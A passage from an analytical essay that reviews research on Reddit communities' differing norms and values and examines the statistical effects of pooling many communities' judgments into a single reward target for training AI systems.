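where *Z* is a comment's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A value with no connection to prosociality would then have a recall of about 16%. Reaching 25% takes more than one and a half times as many highly prosocial comments as chance would supply.

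It's also possible to work out how different the comments with a given value have to be. Suppose their prosociality scores are as spread out as everyone else's, but their average is higher by *d* standard deviations. Their recall is then

$$P(Z > 1 - d),$$

which equals 25% when *d* is about 0.33 and 10% when *d* is about −0.28. This gives the paper's three bands a more natural reading.

| Recall | Values in 2016 | Values in 2022 | Comments with the value are, on average... |
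|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 14 | 10 | At least 0.33 standard deviations more prosocial than upvoted comments in general |
| 10% to 25% | 26 | 41 | Not very different |
| Under 10% | 23 | 20 | At least 0.28 standard deviations less prosocial |

(The columns add up to 63 and 71 because they leave out "N/A".)

Just over half of the supposedly missed values in 2016, and two thirds in 2022, belong to comments that are roughly as prosocial as upvoted comments overall. The chance level depends on how the scores are distributed. It would be 21% if they were spread evenly over their range and 14% if they fell away exponentially from a low peak. Goyal and colleagues don't report the actual share of high comments, though they could easily calculate it.

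The threshold also limits recall for common values. If 16% of the 8,000 comments from 2016 counted as high, that is about 1,270 comments, but GPT-4o had labelled 4,064 as humorous. Even if all 1,270 had been humorous, recall for humour would have been only 31%.

Luck can decide the result for rare values. If a value has only four comments, one high comment gives a recall of 25%, and the chance of getting at least one is about 50%. Some of the micro values may well be this rare. "Resource management" has an average recall of 33.33%, which looks like it was calculated from only a few comments, and 11 values in 2016 had a recall of zero. The 82% figure still gives each of these values the same weight as humour.

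The score seems to detect some of what it should. Prosociality itself, at 46.1%, and agreement, at 43.4%, are among the values with the highest average recall, and both are more than twice the chance level. The score still misses more than half of the comments that GPT-4o called prosocial, which is a weakness in the score or in the labels. Missing nostalgia is a different matter, because nobody designed a politeness model to find it. The 82% mostly reflects that upvoted comments have many qualities besides being supportive, agreeable and polite.

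### Missing comparisons and missing ingredients

Even a well-chosen threshold would not show which qualities members reward, because GPT-4o extracted values only from comments that had done well. Suppose that half of the highly upvoted comments in a gaming subreddit are jokes, and so are 60% of the comments that members ignored. GPT-4o would list humour as one of the subreddit's values even though jokes did worse than other comments. Telling GPT-4o that each comment was a success, and asking it to explain why, makes the problem worse. The researchers could have shown it both high-scoring and low-scoring comments, which they already had for the regressions, without saying which was which.

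The prosociality score is also much narrower than the one Bao and colleagues built in 2021. The 2021 score covered laughter, advice, useful links, thanks and personal disclosure, which overlap with values such as humour, guidance and "personal". Politeness and supportiveness were two of the metrics that had failed to match human judgments, and agreement was not on the 2021 list, so the study in effect tested some of the weaker measures of prosociality.

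The full score would not have worked unchanged, because it describes the conversation beneath a comment rather than the comment itself, and it includes the votes on the replies. But the researchers could have added the parts of it that a single comment can show, such as thanks, links or advice.

These objections weaken the regressions less than the 82% figure, because the regressions compare comments that did well with comments that did not. They support the claim that supportive, agreeable and polite language is associated with high votes in some subreddits and with low votes in more of them. An aggregate target built from these three ratings would therefore often favour comments that got low votes from a subreddit's members. The regressions don't show that members dislike kindness. In r/2007scape, for example, GPT-4o listed prosociality and helpfulness among the values of upvoted comments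 in both periods, alongside humour and nostalgia. A helpful answer about the game can do well there without sounding especially warm.

### Upvoted comments that the language model rejected

GPT-4o classified 135 of the 16,000 comments as "N/A", meaning that they should have received downvotes. Goyal and colleagues read its explanations and sorted them into six groups.

| GPT-4o's objection | Comments |
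|---|---|
| Offensive or derogatory language | 58 |
| Personal attack or harassment | 25 |
| Off-topic or irrelevant | 18 |
| Low effort or no value | 15 |
| Sensitive topic handled insensitively | 10 |
| Controversial or divisive statement | 9 |

These are the clearest conflicts between the two targets in the data, because community members strongly approved of comments that a model with general standards of good behaviour rejected. The first two groups make up 61% of the total, and the researchers found that racism, dark humour and remarks about politics or religion were common themes. They suggest that RLHF had taught GPT-4o to avoid praising controversial material.

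Not every rejection shows the members were wrong. A one-word reply can be a good end to a running joke, but GPT-4o saw only the comment just before it. Insults between friends may also look like harassment to a reader who doesn't know they are friends. The categories describe GPT-4o's reasons, so they don't show how many of the 58 "offensive" comments would have offended the people in the thread.

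Such conflicts look rare, at 0.8% of the sample, but the method probably undercounts them. The prompt presented every comment as a success and asked for its good qualities, so GPT-4o could reject a comment only by contradicting the prompt. Moderators had also presumably deleted many of the worst comments before the researchers drew their sample.

Rejections fell from 122 across 56 subreddits in 2016 to 13 across 12 subreddits in 2022. GPT-4o judged both periods, so a change in the model can't be the cause. Stricter moderation or milder voters might be, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between them. GPT-4o rejected comments from r/AskHistorians in both periods and none from r/2007scape in either, so a community with strict rules can still upvote comments that a general-purpose model rejects.

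### Does kinder wording cause more upvotes?

To advise people on how to write, a platform needs to know whether changing a post's wording would change its score. *The Language of Approval*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, tries to estimate this from 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It covers the posts that start discussions rather than the comments beneath them.

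The main difficulty is that popular authors may write differently from unpopular ones. The researchers therefore recorded each author's activity over two weeks, including how often they posted, how often moderators removed their posts and how many upvotes they usually got. They used this record and the age of the account to estimate how likely each post was to do well, regardless of its wording. Within each subreddit, they then compared posts in the top quarter for the month with posts from the bottom half that had a similar estimated chance of doing well, and adjusted for the date and hour. The analysis of scores started with about 813,000 posts, and the researchers dropped groups that were too small or poorly matched.

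The table shows some of the results. Each odds ratio is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, and the last column applies it to a post that starts with a 25% chance of a high score.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | New chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompt for discussion, as opposed to a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Words for positive emotion, such as "happy" | 1.04 | 25.7% |
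| Words of assent, such as "agree" | 1.02 | 25.4% |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Conjunctions, such as "whereas" | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

Clear writing and an invitation to discuss something matter far more than warmth. Politeness and the overall positivity of a post's tone had no significant effect. Words for positive emotion and agreement helped, but by less than one percentage point. Comparisons, numbers and causal words such as "because" also brought small gains, though they have little to do with being prosocial.

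*The Language of Approval* also reports no significant effect or a slightly negative association for some of the values that GPT-4o had found in upvoted comments, including "historical context", "philosophical" and "dissent". This may be because posts and comments differ, or because GPT-4o named qualities that are common on Reddit whether or not people upvote them.

The penalty for questions is a problem for anyone who wants to use votes as a target. Someone with a broken computer has to ask a narrow question, and answering it is clearly prosocial. But a model trained on these votes would rank the question low, so fewer people would see it and be able to help. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that writing tools ask users whether they want visibility, answers or discussion before giving advice.

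Newcomers, whose accounts were less than 90 days old, had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established users, other things being equal. They also gained more from clear writing. An increase of one standard deviation in readability raised their odds by 65%, compared with 40% for everybody else.

Calling these effects causal assumes that, after all the adjustments, no unmeasured factor influences both the wording and the votes. Images could be such a factor, since the study analysed only text and a good picture can win votes for a badly written post. The researchers simulated hidden factors of different strengths to see how strong one would have to be to erase the main results. For readability, it would have to explain at least 15% of the remaining variance. The strongest factor they had measured, an author's usual score, explained 12%. The results for discussion prompts and questions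 were about as robust.

The effect of toxicity was much more fragile. A hidden factor that explained just 2% would erase it, and even the weakest measured factor they list explained 3%. They did not run this check on words for positive emotion or assent, but those effects are even smaller and probably no more robust. The evidence that kind wording earns a post upvotes is therefore thin, though nothing here suggests that it reduces them.

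The three-part prosociality score predicted which posts would be highly upvoted only a little better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.573, which means that it ranked a highly upvoted post above another post 57% of the time. The same kind of model reached 0.638 with the study's full set of more than 100 features. A model with that many features would be expected to do better than one with a single score, so the prosociality score's closeness to 0.5, or chance, is more informative than the gap between the two models.

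However, these are all averages over 100 subreddits. If politeness helps in an advice subreddit and hurts in a gaming one, as the VASTU results suggest, the average effect can be close to zero even though members of both communities care about politeness.

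## How much do values and norms differ between communities?

Targeting community norms only helps if communities differ in what they reward. Members of a community must also agree to some extent, or there is no local standard for a model to learn. Researchers have studied both questions using surveys, comments that moderators removed, written rules, and models of what members post and upvote.

### What members say they value

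In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users across 2,151 subreddits. For each of up to three subreddits, people ranked nine values by importance, rated how well the community was doing on each, and chose whether it should focus on that value more, less or about the same. The values were quality of content, variety of content, diversity of people, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, safety from offensive behaviour, and democracy, meaning members' input into moderators' decisions.

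The list grew out of a smaller survey by the same researchers, published later as *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2024). They asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe their values in their own words, and sorted the 1,481 responses into 29 subcategories within nine categories. The list is therefore less likely to contain only what researchers care about, but its categories are very broad. "Quality" might mean a sourced essay to a member of r/AskHistorians and a fresh joke to a member of r/2007scape.

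On average, communities ranked quality as the most important value, and size and democracy as the least important. The rankings of some other values differed greatly by topic. News subreddits ranked trust 2.62 places higher than meme subreddits did, out of a possible eight. Subreddits for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, ranked inclusion 1.21 places higher than subreddits for sharing pictures and videos. These comparisons cover few communities (15 for news, 11 for memes and 8 for particular groups), but each community had at least ten responses.

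Weld and colleagues also report that safety was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They say they excluded subreddits with fewer than 15 survey responses, but only 122 subreddits had even ten. At least 225 of these 347 results must therefore come from fewer than ten people each, and some may come from one person. Individual taste could produce numbers like these even if communities did not differ.

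Weld and colleagues conclude that no set of values is common to all online communities. A ranking can't support this conclusion, because some value has to come last, and members who rank safety ninth may still want it.

### Disagreement within a community

The survey also measured how far each member's answer was from the average for their community. For the importance of a value, the typical distance was about 1.8 places. If everybody had ranked the nine values by drawing lots, the community's average would be close to fifth place for every value, and the typical distance would be

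$$\frac{4+3+2+1+0+1+2+3+4}{9} \approx 2.2.$$

Members of the same subreddit therefore disagreed about four fifths as much as people ranking at random. In terms of variance, which uses squared distances, disagreement within communities makes up roughly two thirds of the total. (The share is about 63% if answers are evenly spread and 73% if they follow a bell curve.) The remaining third includes both what Reddit users agree on everywhere, such as the importance of quality, and the differences between communities.

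This weakens the case for a community target based on broad values, but we can infer less from it about norms. Two members of r/AskHistorians could disagree about whether diversity matters more than size and still both want moderators to delete the armour joke.

Safety was the most divisive value within communities. When members rated how safe their community currently was on an 11-point scale, their answers were on average 2.67 points from the community's mean, compared with 1.81 for the other values. Weld and colleagues think it likely that members who feel unsafe have often had bad experiences, and point out that a minority has little effect on an average. A model could therefore predict the community's average view of safety perfectly and still be wrong about how safe the most affected people feel.

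Newer users also saw their communities more favourably. People who had joined Reddit within the past year rated their communities 0.74 points higher for trustworthiness than people who had been there for at least five years. However, the survey could not reach people who had tried a community, disliked it and left.

Moderators and members disagreed most clearly about democracy. Moderators gave it an average rank of 7.22 out of nine, compared with 5.84 for other members of the same communities. Both groups wanted more democracy on average, but moderators wanted a smaller increase (0.15 compared with 0.35, where 0 means no change). Weld and colleagues are describing this difference when they write that moderators want their communities to be "56.7% less democratic". Moderators also placed more importance on safety and engagement than members did. A model trained on moderators' decisions would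 therefore learn a somewhat different standard from one trained on members' opinions.

A platform can predict some of a community's values from simple facts such as its age and size, but not others. Weld and colleagues used a model with 14 such features to distinguish communities in the top quarter for a given answer from those in the bottom quarter. The average AUROC was 0.667. The model did very well on the importance of trust (0.922), but no better than chance on the importance of safety.

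### What moderators remove

Surveys depend on what people say about their communities. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory et al., 2018) instead examines 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed over ten months in 2016 and 2017.

Comparing the removed comments directly would mostly show differences in topic, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to distinguish removed comments from ones that stayed up. They then ran all 2.8 million comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would remove a comment if it were posted there. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers flagged the same comments, sorted each group's flagged comments into ten topics, and had three annotators read examples and name the norm behind each topic.

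| Where the classifiers predicted removal | Norms found | Examples of comments that break them |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everywhere (at least 96 of 100 subreddits) | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, abuse of moderators |
| Mainly in certain groups of subreddits | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only express thanks |
| Mainly in a single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories in r/askscience, past regrets in r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

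The armour joke fits this pattern. r/AskHistorians fell into a group of 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/philosophy, whose moderators remove jokes, personal reactions and small talk. r/2007scape fell into a group of six, mostly about games, where the norm violations that annotators found did not include jokes.

Moderators in one group of 18 subreddits, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/LifeProTips, tend to remove comments that only express thanks, even though they are polite. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a thank-you matters to the two people involved but is noise to everyone else reading the discussion. Bao and colleagues' prosociality score, however, counts these comments as a good sign.

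Communities with opposing beliefs can have similar norms. r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton, which supported rival candidates in the 2016 election, were in the same group. One of the eight widespread norms was against unwelcome views about Trump, but which comments broke it, pro-Trump or anti-Trump, varied by subreddit. A model would have to know the community to apply this norm, although nearly every community had it.

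The counts of 8 Reddit-wide norms and 44 norms in total mostly reflect the researchers' choice to use ten topics per group. That choice allowed at most ten norms for Reddit as a whole but up to sixty for the six multi-subreddit groups, so we can't conclude from the counts that 18% of norms are shared.

The classifiers were also fairly weak. Their average F1 score, which combines how many removals a classifier catches with how often its flags are right, was 71.4%. Half of the test comments had been removed by moderators, so by the usual formula a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 66.7%. Because they are weak, the 96 classifiers probably agree only on comments with unmistakable words, such as slurs. If moderators everywhere also removed subtle baiting, this method could easily miss it.

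Some of the local norms may not be real norms. Those listed for the gaming group include bans on personal anecdotes and on talk about romantic relationships. The example of a banned anecdote is a story about how somebody's parents chose a baby's name. A classifier trained on a gaming subreddit has seen few comments like that, so it may flag the story only because it is unfamiliar. Members of r/2007scape do enjoy some personal stories, and Goyal and colleagues found an upvoted comment about playing the game as a child.

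*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), a follow-up study, labelled just over 40,000 of more than 2 million removed comments, or about 2%, as breaking one of the eight widespread norms. The true share is probably higher, because a comment was labelled only if the classifiers agreed almost unanimously, but the figure still suggests that moderators spend much of their effort on things other than blatant abuse.

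### Rules that contradict each other

Written rules need less interpretation. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, by Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, examined 100,000 subreddits and found that their rules depend on each community's context but share some features across the site. Some communities forbid activities that are the main purpose of others.

| Behaviour | A community that forbids it | A community that wants it |
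|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | r/depression | r/legaladvice |
| Telling a personal story | r/science | r/tifu, where people describe their own blunders |
| Joking | r/askscience | r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience |
| Arguing with the person who posted | r/creepyPMs, a support community* | r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions |

\* Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred this from removed comments rather than from a written rule.

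No single score for advice or personal stories could suit both columns. But the conflicts are narrower than they look, because different rules can serve the same value. r/legaladvice wants advice but bans personal anecdotes, perhaps because one person's divorce is a poor guide to someone else's. r/depression may ban advice because a person in distress often wants someone to listen. Members of both communities could agree that helping people is good and still disagree about which comments help.

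Written rules also leave out many norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that about half of all subreddits had no written rules in 2018, and that most of the norms they found did not appear in any subreddit's rules. In r/AskReddit, for example, moderators seemed to remove comments that cited Wikipedia, although no rule prohibited this. Because moderators write the rules, the rules are better evidence of moderators' views than of members'.

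### How much politeness is too much?

Many norms concern how much of a behaviour is acceptable, whereas a rule usually just allows or forbids it. For example, a group may welcome a little teasing but not a lot. The psychologist Jay Jackson's 1966 return potential model describes such norms with a curve that plots how much the group approves or disapproves against how much of the behaviour somebody displays. The highest point of the curve, called the point of maximum return, marks the amount the group likes best.

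Jackson's model needs to know how a group would react to behaviour that nobody has tried. Park and colleagues estimate this in VALUESCOPE by rewriting real comments. For politeness, the method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites a comment in five versions, from very rude to very polite, while trying to keep the meaning the same. Automatic filters discard about a third of the results.
2. A second model compares pairs of comments and picks the more polite one. A comment's politeness is the share of comparisons it wins, from 0 to 1.
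3. A third model, trained on one subreddit's votes, predicts the net score of the original and of each version, given the same post title and time.
4. Subtracting the original's politeness and predicted score from each version's shows how much the wording changed and how many votes the change would gain or lose.

Each point on the curve is an average over many comments:

$$\text{approval at level } i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \psi_j$$

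Here, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of rewritten comments whose politeness changed by about *i*, and *ψ<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted change in score for one of them. If three comments become 0.2 more polite and their predicted scores change by +5, +3 and +1, the curve's value at 0.2 is the average, +3.

The table shows invented results for two communities, a forum where strangers help each other repair computers and one where old friends trade insults about football.

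| Change in politeness | Change in predicted score, repair forum | Change in predicted score, football forum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −5 | −2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | +3 | −1 |
| +0.4 | +2 | −4 |

Making a comment slightly more polite gains three points in the repair forum but loses one in the football forum, where the added politeness might sound cold or sarcastic. The best change in politeness is +0.2 in the repair forum and −0.2 in the football forum. Real rudeness still loses points in both.

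Park and colleagues studied 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance and found no such reversal for politeness. The politeness curves they describe differ more in strength than in direction. Members of r/askmen, for example, seemed to disapprove of rude comments more than members of r/askwomen did. All four finance subreddits had a predicted penalty for rudeness, and the largest was in r/wallstreetbets, which is famous for its profanity. Every subreddit also preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though by different amounts.

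This seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that prosocial language was associated with lower votes in about half of the subreddits they studied. The choice of subreddits may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Park and colleagues used only direct replies to posts and held the content and timing of each comment fixed. This prevented thank-you replies deep in a thread, which few people see, from distorting their results.

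The curves depend on the model that predicts votes. Given two real comments, the model picked the higher-scoring one in 73.9% of cases, but in only about 62% when its input left out the post title and time. The second figure is more relevant here, because the title and time are the same for every version of a comment. The results for humour in r/askscience conflict. Park and colleagues first report that its members prefer serious comments, but later report that they prefer humorous comments more strongly than members of the other two science subreddits do.

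Comparisons of the same people's comments in different communities don't depend on predicted votes. Users who posted in both r/askscience and r/shittyaskscience were less polite by 0.28 and more humorous by 0.33 in the latter, on scales from 0 to 1. Between r/republican and r/democrats, the same users' comments differed by less than 0.04 on every measure, so political opponents again looked similar, as they did in the removed comments. Communities differ partly because the same people adapt to where they are, not only because they attract different people.

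Norms also change over time. In 2021, members who disliked the atmosphere in r/wallstreetbets started r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new community's preferences became more supportive and less humorous, while the old one's became less supportive and more humorous. A community target built for r/wallstreetbets in 2020 would have become less accurate, even if it had been perfect at first.

### Values in what people write

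Thirteen subreddits are too few to support many conclusions about Reddit as a whole. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora et al., 2024) covered 11,616 subreddits, using posts and comments from 2022 with at least ten upvotes. One model estimated whether each text expressed any of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition, achievement or self-direction (independent thought and action). Another estimated whether the text was for or against the value. Averaging the results within each subreddit gave a profile of its values.

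Subreddits with similar descriptions, or with many users in common, had much more similar profiles than random pairs did. Many of the differences were also unsurprising. Tradition was prominent in r/religion, and r/vegan had a negative stance towards conformity. r/Feminism and r/MensRights differed most in self-direction, which is consistent with earlier surveys of feminists and non-feminists.

A community can discuss a value often without endorsing it. r/atheism is among the subreddits where tradition comes up most, but presumably not because its members value it. The second model is supposed to solve this problem, but it rates r/migraine as opposing hedonism, the value of pleasure. People with migraines probably don't object to pleasure and are just describing their lack of it.

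The models are imperfect on easier questions too. When three people ranked texts by how strongly they related to a value, the first model's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.51, compared with 0.63 between the people themselves. Borenstein and colleagues also found no correlation between the values they extracted from social media and those that people reported in questionnaires. They see the two methods as complementary. The profiles are better evidence of what communities talk about than of what their members would reward.

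### How much is shared, and does it hold outside Reddit?

How much communities' norms differ depends on how broadly one describes the behaviour. Most communities probably agree on broad norms such as "be helpful" or "post good content", and they largely agree on a small set of limits, against slurs, hate speech and personal attacks. They agree far less about particular comments, where a model has to decide whether a joke, a thank-you or a piece of advice is welcome. Most comment removals seem to involve judgements of this kind, although the 2% figure is too rough to establish how large the majority is.

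Even so, communities differ less than their topics and opinions suggest. In the survey, differences between communities explain less than about a third of the variation in how people ranked values. Many subreddits also share norms with dozens of others. A reasonable guess is that many of a model's decisions should depend on the kind of community it is in, and fewer on the specific community.

All of these studies used Reddit, so they can't show that the same pattern holds elsewhere. Weld and colleagues say the pattern still needs testing on platforms such as Twitter and Facebook. Results from Reddit may overstate how much communities have in common, because the company sets a site-wide content policy and bans subreddits that break it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention 4chan's /b/ board and the Something Awful forums as places where members may celebrate behaviour that others consider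 harmful. The results may also overstate the differences, since Reddit gives every community its own name, rules and moderators. On a platform where everybody posts into one feed, local norms have fewer places to form, and it is harder to tell which community a comment belongs to.

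## What is gained and lost by pooling communities into one target?

Pooling means training one model on judgments from many communities without telling it which community each judgment came from. A subreddit with twenty judgments is too small to train a model on, but Reddit as a whole has enough. The drawback is that the pooled model gives the same answer for communities that want different ones. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends mostly on how much the communities differ and how many judgments each one supplies.

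### How pooling picks a winner

Run backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference in reward that a model learns from a preference rate *p*:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a gaming community supplies 60% of the judgments on the armour joke and a history community supplies the other 40%. Suppose also that the players prefer the joke to a sourced paragraph 90% of the time, and the historians prefer it 20% of the time.

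| Judgments used | Rate of preferring the joke | Joke's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Players only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Historians only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 62% | 0.49 |

The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, a mild preference for the joke that neither community shares. A system that always picks the response with the higher reward will post the joke every time, going against the players' preference 10% of the time and the historians' 80% of the time. With a separate target for the historians, the system would go against their preference only 20% of the time.

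Training an assistant on the pooled reward can have nearly the same effect as always picking the winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what the theory of voting implies for learning from human feedback. In the idealized case they describe, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the joke rather than the paragraph by

$$e^{\beta\,(r(\text{joke}) - r(\text{paragraph}))},$$

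where *β* controls how strongly training pursues reward. If the odds start out even, a lead of 0.49 gives the joke a 62% chance when *β* is 1 and a 92% chance when *β* is 5.

The result also depends on the share of judgments each group supplies. The joke stays ahead only while players supply more than 43% of them. If the historians voted often enough to push the players below that share, the target would reverse without anyone's tastes changing.

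Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect of group size using two groups of users with different preferences, simulated by GPT-4. They trained a single reward model on both groups and varied the ratio between them.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
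| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage happens by the time one group is twice the size of the other, so a community doesn't have to be tiny to lose out. At a ratio of 10:1, the model does worse than guessing for the minority. This is a harsh test because it uses groups that disagree, while real communities often share norms.

### What a pooled score measures

With two responses, a pooled model sides with the majority of judgments. With three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the model's input. If a model sees only the text of two replies, the rater's community is hidden context. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after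 the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response:

$$BC(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose the options are the joke, the sourced paragraph and an unsourced guess, and that everyone within a community ranks them the same way. The players (60%) rank the joke first, then the paragraph, then the guess. The historians (40%) rank the paragraph first, then the guess, then the joke.

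| Response | Against the joke | Against the paragraph | Against the guess | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sourced paragraph | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Unsourced guess | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The paragraph wins, although 60% of people prefer the joke. Without the guess, the joke would win. The ranking of two replies therefore depends on which other replies are in the data, even if nobody changes their mind about either one.

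The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. It can therefore favour the paragraph, which the players can live with, over the joke, which the historians rank last. A pooled target can protect a minority in this way if there is a reply that everybody finds tolerable. Critics object that Borda also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

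That protection disappears if developers replace a split among raters with the majority's choice before training, as the survey notes many prominent AI developers do. This amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. The joke wins two, the paragraph one and the guess none, so the joke comes first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the players claim to prefer the guess to the paragraph, the paragraph's Borda count falls from 70% to 40% and the joke wins. On a site with open voting, they could try something similar by downvoting every serious answer.

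Pooling can be especially bad for a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks students whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented point values, that the 20% of students with low incomes would each gain 10 points from the information, while the other 80% would each lose 1 point by reading past it. Including it would benefit students by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But only 20% of students prefer to see it, so a pooled reward model scores including it 1.39 lower than omitting it, and training teaches the chatbot to omit it.

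More data would not fix this. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, the average effect would be −0.6, but every student would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Upvotes have the same limitation, since each one counts equally however much the voter cares. But counting strength of feeling would give more influence to people with extreme preferences.

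Pooling ranks responses by average benefit if disagreement works like random noise that is equally large for every response. This might be roughly true if raters differ mainly because some are tired or careless, but it isn't true of a joke that one community enjoys and another bans.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response instead of giving each one its own free score. The survey describes a proof that such a model can also rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The proof does not show that this happens often.

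### Right on average and wrong for everyone

Testing a pooled model on pooled data can hide all of this. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups answering a question with two options, A and B.

| | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the overall distribution exactly and reverses both groups. Its error is 0 for the whole population and 60 percentage points for each group. This is possible because the overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates,

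$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g),$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share of the population, and many different sets of group rates have the same average. In the joke example, a model could predict that 50% of the players and 80% of the historians prefer the joke. It would be badly wrong about both, but its overall prediction would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%, exactly right.

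The obvious remedy is to test the model on each community separately, but this takes more data. With 100 judgments, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If those judgments are split evenly among ten communities, each community's margin is about 31 points, so only very large errors can be detected.

A community target has the same problem, because it also averages over people who disagree. In Weld and colleagues' survey, for example, members of the same subreddit disagreed about safety. Splitting Reddit into communities removes one source of hidden context but leaves the differences between members.

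### Why small communities gain from pooling

The case for pooling is that small samples are unreliable. If two of a new subreddit's first ten voters like a joke, the share of all members who like it could easily be 40% rather than 20%. Other communities' judgments help in estimating which figure is more likely.

Statisticians combine the two sources through partial pooling, a weighted average of the community's own data and the mean of all communities:

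$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{local average} + (1 - w) \times \text{common mean}, \qquad w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

Here, *t* is the standard deviation of the communities' true rates around the common mean, *s* is the standard deviation of a single judgment, and *n* is the number of local judgments. The average squared error is *s*²/*n* for the local average, because of chance in who voted, and *t*² for the common mean, because communities differ. The formula gives more weight to whichever of the two is more accurate. If *t*, *s* and the common mean are known, this weighting is the best on average across communities.

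Suppose *t* is 0.1, meaning that a community's approval rate for a certain kind of joke typically differs from the mean by ten percentage points. For a yes-or-no judgment with an approval rate near 50%, *s* is about 0.5.

| Local judgments | Weight on local data | Typical error, local data only | Typical error, common mean only | Typical error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 22 points | 10 points | 9 points |
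| 25 | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 80% | 5 points | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 94% | 2.5 points | 10 points | 2.4 points |

The common mean is a much better estimate for a community than its own data when it has only 5 judgments, but adds almost nothing when it has 400. Local data get half the weight at *s*²/*t*² judgments, which is 25 here. That number would fall to about 3 if communities differed by 30 points instead of 10, and rise to 100 if they differed by 5.

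These are average errors, and the error for an unusual community can be much larger. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), the common mean alone beats local data alone exactly when the squared distance between the community and the mean is smaller than *s*²/*n*. Suppose 20% of a history subreddit's members like such jokes, compared with a mean of 60%. With the same values of *s* and *t*, the common mean beats local data only when the subreddit has a single judgment. With 25 judgments, the weighted average is typically off by about 21 points, compared with only 10 for the subreddit's own data.

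The weighted average is much more accurate when its mean comes from similar communities rather than all of Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that r/AskHistorians shares many of its norms with 21 other subreddits, including r/science. If such subreddits had a mean of 25% and varied around it by only 5 points, the weighted average for the history subreddit would typically be off by about 4.5 points. Pooling this way requires first working out which communities are similar.

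Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on individual raters, using it to adjust a shared reward model for 1,394 people who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The model was adjusted for how generously each person scored and how widely their scores varied.

| Method | Typical error on new scores | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for everyone | 25.52 points | – |
| Separate adjustment for each person | 23.73 points | −7.02% |
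| Partial pooling | 23.33 points | −8.58% |

Partial pooling performed best, but fitting each person separately achieved most of the same gain over a single adjustment for everyone. Partial pooling also could not improve predictions of which of two responses a person would prefer, because stretching or shifting all of a person's scores leaves their order unchanged. This kind of correction is therefore not enough for a community that reverses the usual ranking of jokes and sources.

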